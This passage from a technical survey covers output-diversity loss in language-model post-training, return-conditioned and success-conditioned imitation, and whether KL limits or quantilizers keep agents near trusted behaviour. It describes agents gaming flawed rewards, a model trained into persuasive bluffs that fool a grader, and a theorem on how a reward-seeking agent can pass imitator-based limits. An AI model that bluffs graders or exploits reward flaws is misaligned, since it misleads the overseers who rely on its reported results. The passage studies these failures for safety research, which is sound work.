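Raters can't directly cause narrowing that happens before anyone compares answers. Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model on example answers by maximum likelihood. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers after each training stage for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks.

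The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and continued with about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions went straight to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

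| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in the Think version, and more than half in the Instruct version, happened before preference tuning. Fine-tuning on the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the variety that the Think model had lost. Both rounds of fine-tuning used example answers, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than the method. But the comparison isn't clean, because the two sets also differed in format and the models had different starting points.

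Human taste doesn't obviously explain the Instruct version's loss during DPO either, since GPT models judged some of the pairs in its preference data.

RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because its training had little effect on how it wrote stories. An automatic judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the other two versions' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero's 93% therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

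The Think model's stories also show why counting different words can be misleading as a measure of variety. The stories' variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the model's written reasoning to test whether its format had caused the loss of variety. Accuracy fell, but variety did not recover.

### Keeping the subjects while changing the writing

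One experiment gives more direct evidence about the fine-tuning examples by keeping them the same and changing what the model learns from them. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) first compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with their tuned counterparts. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples or fitting them more closely reduced variety. These results make sense if the examples cover only a narrow range, since a more capable model copies that range more accurately.

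Their remedy separates the choice of content from the writing:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

The sum runs over possible descriptions z of the content, such as its topic and setting. R gives the probability of each description for a prompt x, and Q gives the probability of a text y once the description is fixed. Fine-tuning should improve Q but leave R alone. The method has three steps:

1. During pretraining, put a short description of the content before each document.
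2. During fine-tuning, put a description before each answer, but ignore the model's errors in predicting it.
3. When someone uses the model, let it write a description first and then an answer that fits it.

Suppose 80% of the example stories are about dragons. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to write about dragons 80% of the time. The new method teaches it how to write a good dragon story when the description calls for one, but doesn't directly train it to write about dragons more often.

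Springer and colleagues report that their method loses up to six times less variety than ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, their 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap with the base model. This supports the view that narrow examples cause much of the loss. But the method requires descriptions during pretraining, so developers can't simply apply it to a finished model.

### When a model is too varied

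Fine-tuning can also increase variety, and some models start out with too much. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For a distribution p, this chance is

C(p) = Σ p(y)²

One way to measure whether a model's answers are too uniform is to divide the chance that two of its answers match by the same chance for the people it should imitate. If people split evenly between two answers, two people's answers match half the time. If the model splits 90% to 10%, two of its answers match 82% of the time, so the ratio is 1.64 and the model is too uniform. If it spreads its answers evenly over four options, two of them match 25% of the time, so the ratio is 0.5 and the model is too varied.

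On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where programs were compared by structure rather than by exact match, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on people's answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

This is compatible with the finding that more fine-tuning examples reduce variety, because maximum likelihood training moves a model toward the variety of its examples. Springer and colleagues used examples that were less varied than the pretraining data, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from the population they wanted the model to match.

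Skobelev and colleagues also proved that a model close enough to its target must have roughly the right variety:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

The guarantee is weak for open-ended writing. If there are 1,000 equally likely answers, two people match 0.1% of the time. Even if the divergence is only 0.01 in natural-log units, the bound allows two of the model's answers to match 10.1% of the time, about 100 times as often. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean the answers are right. A model that reverses a population's 90% to 10% split has the same variety as the population, but it gives the minority answer 90% of the time.

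### When lost variety is a defect

Training reduces the variety of a model's answers partly by removing wrong ones. Suppose a base model answers an arithmetic question correctly half the time and makes many different mistakes the other half. A model that is always correct will be less varied and better. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, 38% of the drop remained among correct answers, so most of the lost variety was error. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss was real narrowing.

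Stories are a harder case, because tuning can improve each story while making the collection less varied. Someone who asks for one story is better off with the tuned model, but a teacher who asks for 30, or a public that reads thousands, loses variety. Raters who judge one story at a time can't detect that loss.

On contested questions, a narrow default can be reasonable as long as users can get another view by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show that tuning can take away that ability too. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each option reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side, then tested them on new questions.

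The models trained on example answers soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all questions. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. The problem carried over to new topics and, later in training, to answers in the models' own words. DPO and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Mostly, the models could no longer tell which option matched the requested view. Training them only to recognize the matching option restored much of the lost ability and left their defaults mostly unchanged, so a consistent default probably doesn't require losing this ability. However, the initial training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this ability ordinary chat models have lost.

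Dierking and colleagues also propose letting developers set how often each view should appear, then tuning the model to maximize reward while staying close to those shares. In theory, this leaves the proportions of answers within each view unchanged. Suppose ordinary tuning produces individualist answers 95% of the time and the developer wants 50%. An answer that made up a tenth of the individualist answers would still make up a tenth of them, but its overall probability would fall from 9.5% to 5%.

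### What temperature can restore

Raising the temperature adds some variety, but usually doesn't restore the variety that tuning removed. When D K and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for the Olmo 3 Instruct models, only the version without preference tuning changed much. The rate at which its stories resembled each other fell from 99% to 77%, but they still rarely resembled human stories more than they resembled other models' stories.

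The formula for typicality bias suggests one reason. If tuning raised the reference distribution to the power 6, raising each whole answer's probability to the power 1/6 would reverse that sharpening, but it would also remove most of the preference for quality. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the relative probability of an answer whose true quality is 0.5 higher by about 148, and flattening reduces that factor to 2.3. Ordinary temperature is even cruder because it flattens each token choice separately.

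*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two further problems across 14 models. Models put too much probability on a few good tokens, and they don't reliably rank the other good tokens above bad ones. For example, GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

Suppose one good token has a probability of 95%, nine other good tokens share 3.6%, and 1,000 bad tokens share 1.4%.

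| Temperature | Favorite | Other good tokens | Bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 54% | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% | 71% |

Most of the probability that the favorite loses goes to bad tokens, because there are so many of them. If a cutoff first removed every bad token, a temperature of 2 would give the other good tokens 37% of the probability. But top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling all keep only the top of the ranking, so they can't remove every bad token and keep all the good ones when the two are mixed in the ranking.

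To see how mixed good and bad tokens are, Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed a text from each candidate token and had another model judge whether the result was valid. No cutoff kept most of the good tokens without also admitting many bad ones, and larger models did only slightly better. The losses from a strict cutoff also multiply over a text. If it keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of good texts remain possible.

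### An experiment to apportion the blame

To separate the three causes, researchers could start from one base model and vary the examples, the raters and the objective independently. Half the copies would learn from broad examples and half from narrow ones, with the same number of examples, the same sources and similar quality. Simulated raters, some biased toward likely text and some not, would then compare answers whose true quality is known. Researchers would train each combination of examples and raters once with a strong KL penalty and once with a weak one. They would measure variety only among good answers, so that removing errors doesn't count as losing variety.

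Such an experiment could not give raters and objective fixed shares of the blame, because their effects depend on each other. The formula predicts these exponents for equally good answers:

| Raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biased, α = 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The large exponent needs both biased raters and a weak penalty.

Simulated raters would show what a given bias does, but not how biased people are. To measure people's bias, researchers could ask human raters to compare pairs of answers that express the same idea equally clearly, one in more predictable words than the other. Researchers should then estimate α from the log-probability of each whole answer, as the formula requires. They should measure the raters' effect mainly in the copies trained on broad examples, because narrow examples may leave too little variety for biased raters to remove.

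## Does imitating successful runs copy skill or luck?

Developers often train a model to imitate only the runs in which an agent did well. If those runs went well partly by chance, the model can learn to take bad risks that happened to succeed, even with unlimited data and no learning errors. Yet exact imitation of successful runs never lowers the success rate. Both can be true because a high return is not always the right definition of success.

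### Asking for a high return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used return conditioning in *Decision Transformer*. They trained a sequence model on recorded runs, giving it the situation and the return still to come before each action. To use the model, someone sets a target return. The model predicts an action that fits the target and the situation, and the environment responds with a reward and a new situation. The program then subtracts the reward from the target and repeats.

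Many reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward each action brings on average. The Decision Transformer skips this step and, according to its abstract, "simply outputs the optimal actions". What a perfectly trained version outputs follows from Bayes' rule. For an action a, a situation s and a target return g,

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The first factor is how often past behavior chose the action, and the second is how often the action led to exactly that return.

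Suppose action A always gives a return of 1, while action B gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. Each action makes up half of the past behavior. If someone asks for a return of 10, the formula gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0 and B a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. The model therefore picks B every time and gets an average return of −8.

The model has learned the records correctly, since every run that returned 10 had chosen B. But conditioning on a return of 10 discards the losing runs, so the 90% chance of losing 10 has no effect on the choice.

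Asking for a return of 1 would select A every time, but the user would have to know that 1 is the best target. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum, although targets that are too high or too low hurt performance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may also just reflect a weak opponent.

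### Three tests with chance outcomes

Imitating runs that reached a sensible target return can still fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task in which one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The past runs took these two actions and a third equally often. Of the runs that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies that mix and earns about −0.17 on average.

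They also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent left the rightmost column open 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games came from a player who always dropped pieces there. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, the agent received a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the average value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

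| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-Learning | Conditioning on group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. It is 0.80 in the paper's results table, but according to the text, the average return never exceeded 0.2, or about 60% of games won. If 0.80 is right, return conditioning beat Conservative Q-Learning at that game. The other two tasks show the expected failure more clearly. In 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them.

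Paster and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained model can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 10 in the first gamble doesn't meet this condition, because B wins every time in the runs that returned 10 but only one time in ten overall.

Their repair, called ESPER, conditions on the average return of a group of similar runs. It has three steps:

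1. A network sorts the runs into groups that help predict the agent's actions. A second network tries to predict the environment's responses from the groups, and the first learns to make the groups useless for that purpose.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the group's average return.

In the first gamble, the ideal groups are the runs that chose A, with an average of 1, and the runs that chose B, with an average of −8. B's winning and losing runs share a group because they differ only by chance. Asking for an average of 1 then selects A, and no group has an average of 10.

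This method can work well, as the table shows, but it depends on a good model of how the environment responds. Paster and colleagues also warn that the adversarial training in the first step is sensitive to its settings, and that final performance can vary with the grouping.

### When a high target works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave three conditions under which return conditioning comes close to the target:

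- The target return occurs often enough in the data, with probability at least α from every starting situation.
- The environment is almost deterministic, so that any action has its usual result except with probability ε.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

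In the first gamble, rescaled so that returns run from 0 to 1, the highest return has α = 0.05 and B has ε = 0.1. The combination of a rare target and chance outcomes raises the bound to 2.2, which guarantees nothing because no shortfall can exceed 1.

Sometimes no target return produces the best policy. In another example, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of past runs, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and appears in the other 90%. (The paper uses a general ε, set to 0.1 here.) The only possible returns are 0 and 1. Asking for a return of 1 makes the policy choose each action half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time, while always choosing the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

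In a deterministic task, return conditioning finds the best policy if the data cover the best return and the user asks for that return. But good runs may be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task with H steps in which learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) runs, or about ten billion for 20 steps.

The method also has trouble combining the best parts of different runs. Suppose one run earns 6 in its first half and 0 in its second, while another earns 0 and then 5. Both pass through the same halfway point. A model asked for 6 follows the first run and reaches the halfway point with a remaining target of 0, so it continues with the first run's second half, which earns nothing.

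Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, drop the rule that the target must fall by the reward received. At each step, they set the target to the highest remaining return recorded from that situation. In this example, the target would be 6 at the start and 5 at the halfway point, and the model would earn 11 in total. In the gamble, however, the highest recorded return is 10, so taking that maximum literally would again select B.

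### What later tests found

Return conditioning may add little to the simpler method of discarding the worse runs and imitating the rest. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared this filtering with the Decision Transformer, which conditions on return. They used nine datasets of simulated walking and running, with each run's total reward given only at the end. Imitating all runs gave an average score of 38.7, the Decision Transformer 75.4, and imitating only the top 10% of runs 78.2. Filtering won on seven of the nine datasets, although most of those margins were smaller than the variation between training runs. On two robot-arm tasks, filtering succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%.

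Omori and colleagues suggest that when the reward comes only at the end, the Decision Transformer uses the return only to identify which runs were good. Their walking tasks involve almost no chance, so the comparison does not show that filtering avoids copying luck. In the first gamble, the top 10% of runs would be all the winning runs of B (5% of all runs) and an equal number of runs of A. Imitating them would reproduce the original policy, which averages −3.5.

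Random outcomes are not always this damaging. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated a shop that sets prices for perishable stock over 20 periods with random demand. Trained on data from a sensible pricing policy, the Decision Transformer earned 96.3% of the optimum, a simpler return-conditioned network earned 97.0%, and plain imitation earned 96.8%. Luck probably mattered less because it partly averages out over 20 periods and no single price is a big gamble.

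When 90% of the recorded prices were random, both return-conditioned methods fell to about 86%, while plain imitation stayed at 95% or above. Rawat attributes the drop to a lack of data supporting the high target. The experiment did not separate this effect from luck.

### Why imitating success cannot lower the success rate

In the example where no target worked, the original policy succeeded only 18% of the time, so conditioning on success still raised the rate to 50%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. Here, each run either succeeds or fails, and the new policy copies how often each action occurred in the successful runs. Its formula is

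new(a | s) = old(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the chance that the old policy eventually succeeds after taking action a, and V(s) is its chance of success before choosing. Actions with an above-average chance of success become more likely, and the rest become less likely. An idle action that is as common in successes as in failures keeps its probability.

For a single decision, the new success rate is the average of Q under the new policy:

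Σ old(a) × Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q) / V

A variance cannot be negative, so the success rate cannot fall. For longer tasks, Russo shows that the same kind of gain holds in every situation and that later improvements cannot undo earlier ones.

The relative gain in a single decision is Var(Q) / V², which Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the old policy's random choice of action affects the chance of success, and it is zero if every action is equally good or the policy always takes the same one.

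Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy picks each half the time. The action-influence is (0.005 / 0.5)², or 0.0001. After conditioning on success, the new policy picks the better action 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better action would raise it to 50.5%, so one round closes 1% of the gap. Each further round, using fresh runs from the new policy, multiplies the odds of picking the better action by about 1.02. It takes about 230 rounds for the policy to pick it 99% of the time.

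Russo also proved that success conditioning is equivalent to a trust-region step, an update that improves the policy as much as possible while limiting how far it moves. Here the distance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(new‖old) = Σ old(a) × [new(a) / old(a) − 1]²

The data automatically limit how far the new policy moves from the old one. In each situation, that distance equals both the action-influence and the relative gain from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. A developer can therefore estimate this gain before running the new policy by comparing the two policies' action probabilities.

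This divergence heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare actions. Raising an action's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a divergence of about 0.98, while the KL divergence from the new policy to the old is only about 0.04 in natural-log units. Success conditioning therefore makes conservative updates, and it typically fails by changing the policy very little.

### Turning returns into successes

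The guarantee also applies to the gamble. If success means a return of 10, conditioning on it doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. The policy gets better at what the user asked for, but the user presumably wanted a high average return.

To apply the guarantee to the average return, Russo rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and marks each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gamble, a return of −10 becomes 0, a return of 1 becomes 0.55, and a return of 10 becomes 1. A run of A therefore counts as a success 55% of the time and a run of B 10% of the time. Conditioning on success gives A a probability of 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.1), or about 85%.

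The average return rises from −3.5 to about −0.4. That is still worse than always choosing A, but a second round would raise the share of A to about 97% and the average return to 0.7. Winning runs of B still count as successes here, but its losing runs now affect the result too.

The rescaling has to be linear. Some algorithms start from a related idea, control as inference, which weights each run in proportion to e^(return/temperature). At a temperature of 1, a win of 10 gets a weight of about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a return of 1, and conditioning selects B 99.9% of the time. Rawat explains that this makes a policy seek risk because it treats favorable outcomes as if the agent could bring them about. Standard algorithms correct this by keeping the environment's true probabilities fixed. The weights then depend on the average returns of 1 and −8, and A is selected more than 99.9% of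 the time.

### When a high threshold rewards volatility

Linear rescaling can make progress very slow. If the gamble were part of a larger task with returns from −1,000 to 10, the chances of success would be 99.1% for A and 98.2% for B, and conditioning on success would raise A's share only from 50% to 50.2%. Counting a run as a success only if its return reaches a threshold can separate the actions more sharply.

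Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms, which the old policy pulls equally often. One arm averages a reward of 0.9 and usually gives rewards close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with many rewards near 0 or 1. A fairly high reward threshold favors the 0.9 arm because it passes reliably. If the threshold is too high, though, the volatile arms pass more often than the 0.9 arm, and the new policy's average reward falls below the old policy's.

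The table works through a simplified version in which all 99 volatile arms have the same distribution, from the middle of Russo's range.

| What counts as success | Share of the special arm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Chance equal to the reward | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the special arm passes 92% of the time and each volatile arm 30%. At 0.99, the special arm passes 1.5% of the time and each volatile arm 6.4%. A developer who keeps raising the threshold to get better examples eventually selects for arms that sometimes return almost 1 rather than the arm with the highest average reward.

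Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. The first-order improvement from conditioning on a substitute test, divided by the improvement from the true success measure, is

√(influence under the test / influence under the true measure) × correlation

The correlation is between how much each action helps to pass the test and how much it helps to reach the true aim. A stricter test may increase the first factor, but it does harm once the correlation turns negative. In the gamble, a threshold above 1 makes the correlation −1, and the average return falls by 4.5, about 1.4 times its rise under the linear rescaling.

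### Sampling is safe, but the likeliest action may not be

The guarantee applies to a policy that samples its actions from the new probabilities, not to one that always takes the most likely action. As an illustration (not from Russo), suppose past behavior chose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and that A succeeds 30% of the time and B 90%.

| Policy | Chooses A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
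| Original, sampled | 90% | 36% |
| Conditioned on success, sampled | 75% | 45% |
| Conditioned on success, likeliest action | 100% | 30% |

Action A accounts for three quarters of the successes only because the original policy chose it so often. Always taking the most likely action therefore means always choosing A, which does worse than the original policy. This happens even though every training example was a success and the model fitted them perfectly, and luck did not cause the error.

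Lowering the temperature causes the same problem more gradually. Sampling from the conditioned policy at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of A over B from 3 to 9, which restores the original split of 90% A and 10% B and erases the gain from conditioning. At any temperature below 0.5, the success rate is lower than it was before conditioning.

Repeating the conditioning with fresh samples solves the problem in this case. After a second round, the two actions are equally likely and the success rate is 60%. After a third, B's probability is 75%, so taking the most likely action becomes the better choice. A developer who switches to greedy decoding after the first round would miss this improvement.

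### Luck in plain text and in tool use

When a language model writes an answer without using tools, each token it chooses is added to the text, and the environment introduces no randomness. If a fixed test accepts the text, it will accept the same text again, so success depends only on the tokens the model chose. The model may have chosen a good token by chance, but training can make that choice more likely.

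An agent that uses tools also depends on things it does not control, such as which results a search engine returns, whether a website is up, and whether a customer changes their mind. Successful runs contain an unusually large share of favorable responses. A model can learn the actions in those runs but cannot reproduce the responses.

Russo's guarantee still holds for exact success conditioning in such environments, because Q averages over the environment's chance responses. The difficulty is that a trained model only approximates the exact policy, and it learned from situations that may be rare in actual use. Russo bounds the resulting difference in success rate between the trained and exact policies by

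√(M × Δ / 2)

where Δ is the model's excess training loss over a whole run. M compares how often a situation occurs in successful runs with how often it occurs when the exact policy acts, taking the situation where this ratio is largest.

In plain text generation, M is 1. Suppose instead that an agent has to call a tool that works 10% of the time, and that the tool worked in almost all successful runs. A working call then appears in nearly every training run but in only about a tenth of real ones, so M is close to 10. If Δ is 0.02, the worst-case bound grows from 10 percentage points to about 32. The increase comes from having hardly any training examples of what to do when the tool fails.

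Developers can reduce this problem by running the same task several times under varied conditions and comparing how often each approach succeeds. They should also keep successful runs in which the agent recovered from a failed call, since the agent can learn from them what to do when a call fails.

### When the test of success makes mistakes

A fallible test can bring the problem back even in plain text. If a test checks only the final answer to a four-option multiple-choice question, flawed reasoning followed by a random guess passes a quarter of the time and becomes a training example. A test can also have a consistent weakness, such as accepting confident bluffs.

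Suppose a model writes a correct proof 30% of the time, a persuasive bluff 10% of the time and an obvious error 60% of the time. A grader accepts 60% of the correct proofs, 90% of the bluffs and none of the obvious errors. After each round, the developer conditions the model on passing the grader and generates new attempts.

| Rounds of conditioning | Correct proofs | Bluffs | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
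| 0 | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% | 73% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% | 82% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the obvious errors. After that, only correct proofs and bluffs remain, and the grader rates bluffs higher. By the fifth round, the model is correct less often than it was at the start.

The pass rate rises in every round, as Russo's theorem implies, so a developer who monitors only that rate would see steady progress. To detect the decline, the developer would need to check the accepted proofs separately, using a test that does not share the grader's weakness.

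## Does staying close to a trusted model prevent bad behavior?

A developer who can't write a perfect reward could still keep an agent close to a model of how trusted people behave. If the agent may only take actions that are fairly likely under that model, it should rarely do things those people would never do, even for a high reward. This works if the model gives those actions almost no probability. But a model that only predicts what people do can't always rule them out in new situations, and an agent that searches for reward can find them.

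The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* describes someone who asks a device to get their mother out of a burning building. The device blows up the building, which throws her out. The post argues that current training methods make such solutions less likely because they change the probabilities of actions only a little at a time. A model that has learned to lead people out through the front door would rarely try explosives unless something similar had worked before. The post claims only that such behavior becomes less likely, and leaves open whether the trend will last.

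### Choosing at random from the best one percent

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers (2016) provide an exact guarantee based on this idea. Her paper's abstract, included in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose the most profitable plan. A q-quantilizer takes the plans that trusted people might choose, ranks them by profit, and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often those people would choose each plan.

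Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted people take action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions outside the best fraction drop to zero. The rest have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each by q to make them sum to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

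Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what the trusted people would cause. The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose one in a million of a trusted trader's plans would crash the market and do $10 billion of damage. The trader's expected harm is $10,000 per plan. In the worst case, all of those plans are among the most profitable 1%. The quantilizer then causes a crash one time in 10,000, and its expected harm is $1 million per plan. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a maximizer chooses it every time.

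The limit applies to good actions too. If the trader would find a brilliant strategy once in a billion plans, the quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million. Risk also builds up over repeated use. At one crash in 10,000 plans, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 plans is about 10%. The agent must rank whole plans, because the factors multiply if it quantilizes each step separately. For a ten-step plan, the limit would be 100¹⁰ times the original harm, which is too high to guarantee any safety.

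*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some places. The agent explores everywhere, lists the places where the observed reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random to stay in. If 100 places qualify and one of them qualifies only because of a faulty sensor, the agent ends up there 1% of the time. A maximizer would always go there if the faulty reading were the highest.

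### When the guarantee fails

The trusted people's record can look harmless because hidden benefits cancel hidden harms. Suppose half of a trader's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plans are slightly more profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those, and the average hidden effect falls to −100. The expected harm only doubles, from 50 to 100, which is within the formula's limit, but the quantilizer no longer chooses the beneficial plans that offset it.

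Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extended Taylor's guarantee to cover this. If the average hidden effect of the demonstrations is at least −k and no single hidden effect is better than c, the quantilizer's average hidden effect is at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q

In the example, k is 0 and c is 100, so the limit is −100, which matches the actual result. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee.

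Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, the agent was supposed to drive a car out of a valley but was rewarded for moving right. In another, it was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop but was rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, it was supposed to play pinball but could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated the recorded human runs that scored highest on the flawed reward, much like the filtering method in the previous section.

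In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw and did worse than the quantilizers on the true goal. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. So the method didn't help in the one place the theory covered. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer.

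### What a KL limit allows

Developers of chat models usually limit the KL divergence from a reference model instead. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats (6.6 bits), from the trusted distribution. But a KL limit of 4.6 nats allows far more than the quantilizer does. KL divergence is an average, so an agent can stay within the limit by behaving normally most of the time and departing drastically from the trusted distribution in one rare act.

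| Chance of the act under the trusted model | Highest chance with a 0.01-quantilizer | Highest chance with a KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 25% |

A KL limit is still much better than some alternatives. If the trusted model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, any policy that might take it has an infinite KL divergence, so the limit rules it out. If a developer instead limited the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, to 1%, the agent could take a catastrophic action 1% of the time even if the trusted people never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely.

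### Close to the imitator, far from the people

The guarantee described so far applies to an agent that stays close to the behavior of the trusted people themselves. In practice, developers have only a model that predicts those people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the guarantee doesn't extend to an agent that stays close to the model.

Suppose trusted people take a harmful shortcut once in a billion cases, a model that imitates them gives the shortcut a probability of one in 1,000, and a tuned agent takes it every time.

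| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| People to imitator | 0.001 nats |
| Agent to imitator | 6.9 nats |
| Agent to people | 20.7 nats |

The imitator is an excellent model of the people by the usual measure, the forward divergence that maximum likelihood training reduces, because that measure hardly penalizes putting a little probability on something people almost never do. The agent's divergence from the imitator is moderate, but its divergence from the people is three times as large, and would be infinite if the people never took the shortcut. The KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour, so the agent can be far from the people even when both are close to the imitator.

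A better imitator would give the shortcut less probability. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about how far this improvement can go in situations the imitator hasn't seen.

### The theorem

The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data.

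Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the agent's utility function, which might simply add up its rewards, and let E be an event that happens for the first time now. Let ξ be the imitator and h the history so far. For any target v below the highest expected utility that the agent could achieve, there is a policy π that exceeds the target and satisfies

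KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) + d

measured in bits. The third term is the length of a number that the program needs to know when to stop searching for a better plan. The constant d covers the code for the search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The divergence covers everything the agent does from the event to the end of its life, however long that is.

The proof builds the policy into the imitator's own hypotheses:

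1. Take any program that predicts the people well, and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then follows the plan with high utility.
2. The variant needs only Δ extra bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the formula, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
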